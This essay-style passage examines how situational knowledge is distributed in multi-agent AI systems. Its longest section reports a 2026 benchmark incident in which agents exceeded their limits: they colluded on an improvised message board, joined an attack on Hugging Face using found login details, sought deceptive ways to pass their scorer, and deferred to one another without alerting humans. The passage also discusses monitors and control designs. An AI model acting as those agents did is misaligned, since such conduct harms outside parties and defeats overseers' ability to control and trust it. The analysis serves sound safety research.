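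### Human direction of AI research in 2026

AI companies' own research is a fairly demanding test of that argument, because the companies compete intensely and have the most capable systems. Two of them published self-reported figures in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. But people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, for example, they temporarily shut down the service that training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised the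 company's research infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is limited evidence that people direct the work, because the output was measured in tokens, and a decision about what to study can take one sentence while the code for the study takes thousands of lines. Stronger evidence is that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That count doesn't distinguish between correcting a file name and rethinking the experiment.

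Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The word has a technical meaning in a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the relevant levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 | Performs large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
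| AL5 | Works fully autonomously, from finding the problem to deploying the solution |

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, but the rise was fast on either account. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which may show more reliably who did a task than who thought of it.

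"Leading" therefore doesn't mean choosing the research agenda. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. The company compares this to a career, in which new employees fix the problems they're given and the most senior ones decide which problems are worth working on.

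However, a system that completes most of a task from a high-level prompt has to plan that task, and it may create workers of its own. OpenAI's counts of agents running at once include those that other agents started. People at these companies thus mostly assign whole tasks where they once assigned pieces, and an AI system that knows the purpose of its task plans the rest. That system is an informed orchestrator, even though people remain above it.

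People also see very little of what the agents under them do. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. The people who direct the work know its purpose, but they depend on software to select what they see of the agents' actions. Human orchestrators at this scale have the same difficulty as an AI orchestrator that reads only its workers' status entries.

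### Separate proposers, critics and executors

Drexler later developed his view into the open agency model, which separates roles that a single agent would combine. Several generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Further agents then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors report problems that might require a new plan. Drexler intended this for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thought a single agent could be efficient and unproblematic for tasks such as driving a car.

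In the billing example, three models might each draft a plan for the move. A critic points out that one plan would lose the old invoices, and the finance director chooses between the other two. The workers carry out the chosen plan while a monitor compares trial invoices with real ones.

This design spreads some of the knowledge across more components instead of removing it. Each of the three proposers needs information about what the firm wants from the move and when, or its plan will be useless. The critic needs this information too, because it can't flag the loss of the old invoices unless it has been told that the firm needs them. Only the workers can do without most of the purpose facts. Drexler doesn't claim otherwise, and he notes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and that very capable models could fill any or all roles.

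The protection comes from limits on what each component can do with its knowledge. A proposer writes a plan but has no part in carrying it out, and the system discards most proposals. The plan must also be explicit enough for other components to act on, so it can't stay hidden inside the model that produced it. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. People may still fail to understand a long technical plan, and a clear description can leave out its worst consequence.

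The chance that every critic misses a dangerous flaw depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If three critics each miss a flaw 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it 10% of the time, just as identical workers would all vote for the same mistake. Drexler therefore calls for diverse critics, but he proposes an architecture and does not measure how diverse the available models are.

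### Limited parts of a planner

A more detailed proposal, *Honest Agency Through Decomposed Coordination*, starts from the view that a single well-informed coordinator concentrates risk. It splits coordination into seven jobs and uses simple programs wherever they are sufficient. The last column of the table adds what each part would need to know in the billing example.

| Job | Proposed implementation | What it would need to know |
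|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Code and a narrow language model | What the firm wants moved, and why the date matters |
| Ranking the pieces | Simple rules and forecasts | The deadline and which pieces depend on others |
| Allocating resources | Rules and budgets | The spending limit |
| Choosing workers | A lookup table | What each worker can do |
| Combining results | Statistics and checks | What a complete result contains |
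| Handling exceptions | A fixed list of situations and responses | Which failures must stop the move |
| Monitoring progress | Measurements and thresholds | The schedule |

Most of these parts can work from a date, a limit or a list that someone derived from the job's purpose. But the part that splits the task has to interpret the request, so it needs nearly all the facts about the job's purpose that an undivided orchestrator would need.

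The proposal's own example, a research project, confirms this. The strategy layer at the top is an older model, at about the level of GPT-3.5, with some fixed rules. It receives the human goal, a list of available components and a budget, and returns a ranked list of approaches. A newer model then plans one subtask at a time without seeing the overall plan. The strategy layer is meant to be the weaker of the two because it persists across the whole project and would do more damage if it schemed. An older model probably also knows less about itself and infers less from hints, though it still knows the goal.

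This protection could substantially reduce performance. The strategy layer can't see intermediate results or change the plan once work has begun, and the proposal includes no test of how often such a system succeeds. The closest evidence comes from Mallick and colleagues' planner, which never read what its workers wrote. It completed far fewer runs than an orchestrator that read everything, even though, unlike the strategy layer, it could revise its plan. Using a weaker model may reduce performance further, as AOrchestra's lower score with a small untrained orchestrator suggests. Ngo's doubt that systems assembled from bounded parts could compete with unified ones applies strongly to this design.

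Mallick and colleagues' planner did resist far more attacks, so the loss may be worth accepting where a malicious web page or email is the main danger. But keeping a planner away from untrusted data mostly withholds deployment facts, and the planner still gets the purpose of the task from the user.

Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, suggests limiting the orchestrator's knowledge at an earlier stage. He expects large models to specialise in understanding requests, holding context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models supply the detailed expertise. Such an orchestrator needs to know what to ask more than it needs to know the answers, so developers could filter and rewrite its training data, then give it selective access to outside sources. In his 2019 report, Drexler imagined a similar approach, a competition to make learning systems as compact as possible, which would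 remove information they didn't need. For example, a program can play Go brilliantly without knowing that it is playing a game.

Filtering is best suited to self facts and general knowledge about how people test and oversee AI, because models learn these in training and an orchestrator seems to need them least. It might not remove them completely, since models can work out a fact from examples that only imply it. It also can't remove purpose facts, which come with each new job. An orchestrator that lacks all this knowledge could still be powerful. Drexler warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own.

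### Whether the question repeats one level down

Dividing the planner mostly leaves open which component knows the purpose of the work. Whatever splits the task must read the goal, and if designers divide that component too, something has to decide how its parts share the work. That decision can ultimately fall to a procedure the designers wrote in advance, a person, or an AI component that understands the goal. The proposal for limited coordinators describes several levels of coordinator, none with a global view. Yet the top-level one coordinates the overall project, so it must know what the project is trying to achieve even if it sees little of the detail, much like the manager of Drexler's chemical plant.

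Division changes more for the other kinds of fact. The scheduler has to be told that approval takes two days, but not who gives it or what happens if the system goes ahead without it. The component that checks spending doesn't have to be told that the database is live. Designers can withhold each of these facts from the component that makes the plan, and none of the seven jobs obviously requires information about how developers trained the system. But as with Carlsmith's modular chief executive, the parts might together do what none could do alone, depending on what they pass to one another.

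The proposal also includes a safeguard that works against dividing the work among uninformed components. Several coordinators plan independently and must agree on major decisions, and disagreements go to a person or a more cautious fallback. This would help catch a coordinator that makes a mistake or tries to deceive its overseers. But each coordinator needs to know the goal, the available components and the budget to plan independently, so a system with three coordinators would have three informed planners where an ordinary design has one.

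## Systems in which no component has the whole picture

Dividing the planner gave several components the knowledge that one had held. Knowledge could also be spread so thinly that no component has a full account of the task, and then it would be false that the orchestrator holds the missing facts. Carlsmith's modular chief executive is an imagined example. Real examples exist among people, and something similar developed among AI agents in July 2026.

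### Prices and ship navigation

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described what happens when tin becomes scarce. A mine may have closed, or someone may have found a new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises, and many firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, though most of them don't know the cause. Hayek argued that a central planner couldn't manage this as well, because the relevant facts concern particular times and places, and the people who know them can't pass them all on.

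The example of markets is a good argument against expecting an orchestrator to hold every deployment fact. But a market as a whole has no purpose, even though each firm in it knows its own, whereas an orchestrator-worker system has a client who wants one particular thing. A worker can learn from a price that something is scarce without learning what the client wants. Markets also depend on property law, contracts and money, which prices don't supply.

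A ship's crew does share a single task. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a US Navy crew worked out their ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the direction of each. Another crew member recorded the directions, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The sailors taking the sightings didn't need to know the ship's position, and the plotter didn't need to see the landmarks.

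No member computed the ship's position alone, but the plotter ended up with it and knew what it was for. The plotter therefore resembles an orchestrator that combines results. Much of the knowledge the group used also came from outside it. Surveyors had made the chart, the Navy had set the procedure and trained the crew, and a captain decided where the ship should go.

In one episode, the ship's main compass failed and the crew had to work out each direction with extra arithmetic. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums. Hutchins found that this division came largely from individuals adjusting to what their neighbours were doing, without anyone planning it. So a group can divide a task without an orchestrator, at least when its members have trained for the task and already know what result they need.

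### Ten minutes on a fragment

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces that others handle without knowing the rest. Ought (2018) describes two web apps for such experiments. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking smaller ones, while Relay let them divide a problem however they liked.

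In the relay experiment, people took ten-minute turns working on mathematical problems, using written notes left by earlier participants. In a comment in *Solving math problems by relay*, one participant mentioned a problem about prime numbers that required a fast way to check whether a number is prime. Writing that check fitted into one turn and "didn't need understanding of the full problem". But someone had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the check, and the notes had to include that conclusion. The participant later documented personal projects more carefully, which suggests how much the method depends on the notes.

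By October 2019 Ought had switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work. More than 60 participants were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on the experiments, in which a judge could read only 650 characters. Unlike in the relay, the expert can have the whole picture, so the question is whether people who each see a fragment can tell when the expert is wrong.

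Evans (2020) reported in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that participants exposed some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Small error rates add up over several steps, as they do in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

Ought thought that larger trees of questions, different guidelines and evidence beyond direct quotations would help. Relying on quotations may have caused some of the disagreement, since a quotation can look convincing or irrelevant depending on the text around it. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, later commented that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no further updates. The experiments are weak evidence against factored cognition in general, but they show that checking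 a fragment can take more context than the fragment contains.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were apparently impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

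On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place in shared software where other agents could read what it wrote, and asked for ideas. Others replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They had six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model,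 and the rest mostly on an unreleased research model. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

The table sorts what a typical agent on the board knew into the four kinds of fact.

| Kind of fact | What it knew from its own run | What it could learn from the board |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Its own task | That many others also had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the scorer |
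| Deployment | Which tools and software it could reach | That many other agents were running, and what they had gained access to |
| Overseer | That it could use only the specified flaw | Theories about how the scorer would judge its work |
| Self | How much of its budget remained | That some agents were duplicates with exactly the same task |

The purpose facts were hardly divided. Each agent had its own complete task, and those with impossible tasks could all understand the shared aim of getting the scorer to pass them anyway. The agents mainly pooled deployment facts and guesses about the scorer. They often understood each other's very terse messages, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models.

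### Coordinators that nobody appointed

PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board, did not realise that it had done so. It thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. About ten hours later it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor decided that the agents should delegate work instead of each doing everything, and began assigning them pieces of research.

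It became the nearest thing the board had to an orchestrator. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. That is a lot of influence for one agent out of 1,200, but most assignments still came from elsewhere. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other coordinators became more active.

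Those others directed the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a series of separate decisions. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had login details. A different agent found some the next day. After a further discovery, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. The agents JAN183411 and LILY then assigned them parts of the work. The successor sent some assignments too, but it wasn't a main coordinator. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the benchmark, and seemed to lose interest when the agents it had asked to look found no connection.

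Reading the board usually seems to have been enough to draw an agent in, without an assignment. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, while only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

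The agents also developed coordination rules, such as asking others to hold off or veto a plan. Once, an agent's shared file disappeared and the agent didn't respond. A teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The file's owner later thanked the teammate. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then went ahead. Rules like these let a group act without a central decision, though they work poorly if members don't read the messages in time.

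It is unclear whether the attack depended on its coordinators. The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped running by early 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and the attack had not achieved the agents' goal. Any of these could explain the fall.

### What the messages changed

The board allowed the group to learn things that no agent could have learned alone. Agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Some therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped, so the agent that gathered this evidence could never read it. Several of these experiments put the agent's own task at risk. To run the experiments, some agents recruited others that had little budget left. One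 attempt, with technical help from about six other agents, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Agents didn't always learn more by pooling their observations. When their software environments began to reset unexpectedly, some blamed a shortage of memory, until others reported resets without a shortage. Some then predicted the next wave of resets from very little data and were wrong. The group seemed to learn something definite only after an agent set up automatic records, and what it learned was a minor detail.

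Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Their most important belief, which they drew from the ExploitGym paper, was that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the permitted flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass the nonexistent check. Nobody on the board knew the check was missing, and sharing messages spread the mistake to new arrivals.

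Messages also affected how agents treated facts about what they were allowed to do. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them wrote that since the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, "We should continue." Another agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. In both cases the agents looked to one another for a decision that belonged to people. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

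Training helps to explain why the agents trusted the board so readily. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool when one model delegates work to others. It thinks the research model generalised from this to improvised channels, and it found that training had sometimes reinforced such behaviour even when the official tool was switched off. The agents were therefore already inclined to cooperate when they entered the evaluation, although OpenAI meant them to have no contact with each other.

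Knowledge was similarly scattered among OpenAI's own staff. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. In late June, responders to a security alert connected suspicious activity to another board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. The company had most of the relevant facts before the attack, but apparently no one had put them together.

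### Failed isolation or a failed claim

The incident partly contradicts the relocation claim, because AI agents carried out a long project with no designated orchestrator. The detailed knowledge was spread over a message board and hundreds of contexts, and even the most active coordinator knew only part of what was happening. A developer who relied on closely monitoring one orchestrator, believing that it must hold all the situational awareness, would have had nothing to monitor.

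But these agents were very different from uninformed workers. Each had a whole task and powerful tools, and many had a budget for days of work. They could all read the board, so any of them could have built up a broad picture, and several learned enough to direct others. A system would count fully against the claim only if it did useful open-ended work without any component knowing the purpose, and here almost every component knew it. The group also never managed to deceive the scorer, which was its main aim, during the period the investigators studied, although it did things the investigators doubt a single agent could have done.

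The failure of isolation may be a more practical lesson. OpenAI hadn't told the agents that others were running, but a shared piece of software revealed it. The same could happen in an orchestrator-worker system if workers that never receive messages from one another can write to the same folder or database. Workers might then learn from one another what had been withheld from them, and an orchestrator that reads only their final messages wouldn't see it.

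### Measuring what only the group knows

Stories about groups can obscure whether a group has information its members lack or its members all know the same thing. Information decomposition can distinguish these cases. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use it before they claim that a multi-agent system is more than the sum of its parts.

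The method starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of $T$, and $H(T \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains on average once $X$ is known. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two sources, the total information about $T$ has four parts:

$$I(\{X_1, X_2\};T) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S.$$

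$U_1$ is the information only the first source provides, $U_2$ is what only the second provides, the redundancy $R$ is what both provide, and the synergy $S$ is what is available only from the two together.

Suppose that in the billing example the data worker and the code worker each toss a coin to choose between cents and dollars. The bills will be right only if the choices match. Knowing the data worker's choice leaves the chance of a match at 50%, because the code worker is equally likely to have chosen either unit. Only someone who knows both choices can tell whether they match, so this question has one bit of synergy and no redundancy. The table compares it with two other questions, assuming that each worker independently has a 50% chance of having finished.

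| Question | Information from one worker | Information from both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally likely deadlines applies, if both briefs state it? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Did both workers choose the same unit? | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Have both workers finished? | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits |

Synergy in this sense isn't knowledge that anyone can use. The two workers' choices together determine whether the bills are right, but customers will still get wrong bills unless something compares those choices. An orchestrator that combines results makes that comparison. A useful test for groups therefore has to show that the joint information affects what the group does next.

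*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes such a test, built around a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They don't know how many agents there are or what the others guessed, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 100 and everyone guesses 15, the total is 150. If everyone then drops to 5, the total is 50, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. To succeed, the agents have to react differently to the same feedback, for example with half staying at 15 and half dropping to 5.

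Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a persona with a job and personality, and some received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his tests compares how well the group's error $V$ predicts its own next value with how well the separate guesses $X_k$ predict it:

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

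A positive result suggests that the whole carries predictive information that no part carries alone. The result can be negative even when there is synergy, because the measure subtracts information that several agents share several times. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents and compared the results with shuffled data to rule out chance.

Both tests showed signs of synergy in all three conditions, but mostly when results were combined across groups. On the first test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The combined results were highly significant. The evidence therefore supports a general tendency much better than a claim about any one group.

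Synergy alone also didn't amount to coordination. Sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents were instructed to think about others. Even then, three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents mostly aligned with the common feedback rather than forming a more complex arrangement. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl cautions that synergy and performance develop together and are hard to separate, and that he used only one task.

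The game resembles Hayek's market more than a system of uninformed workers. Like a price, the feedback shows each agent which way to adjust without showing what the others are doing, and all the agents know the aim. The program that runs the game stores the target, adds up the guesses and announces the result, so one component does have the whole picture, though it needs no understanding to use it.
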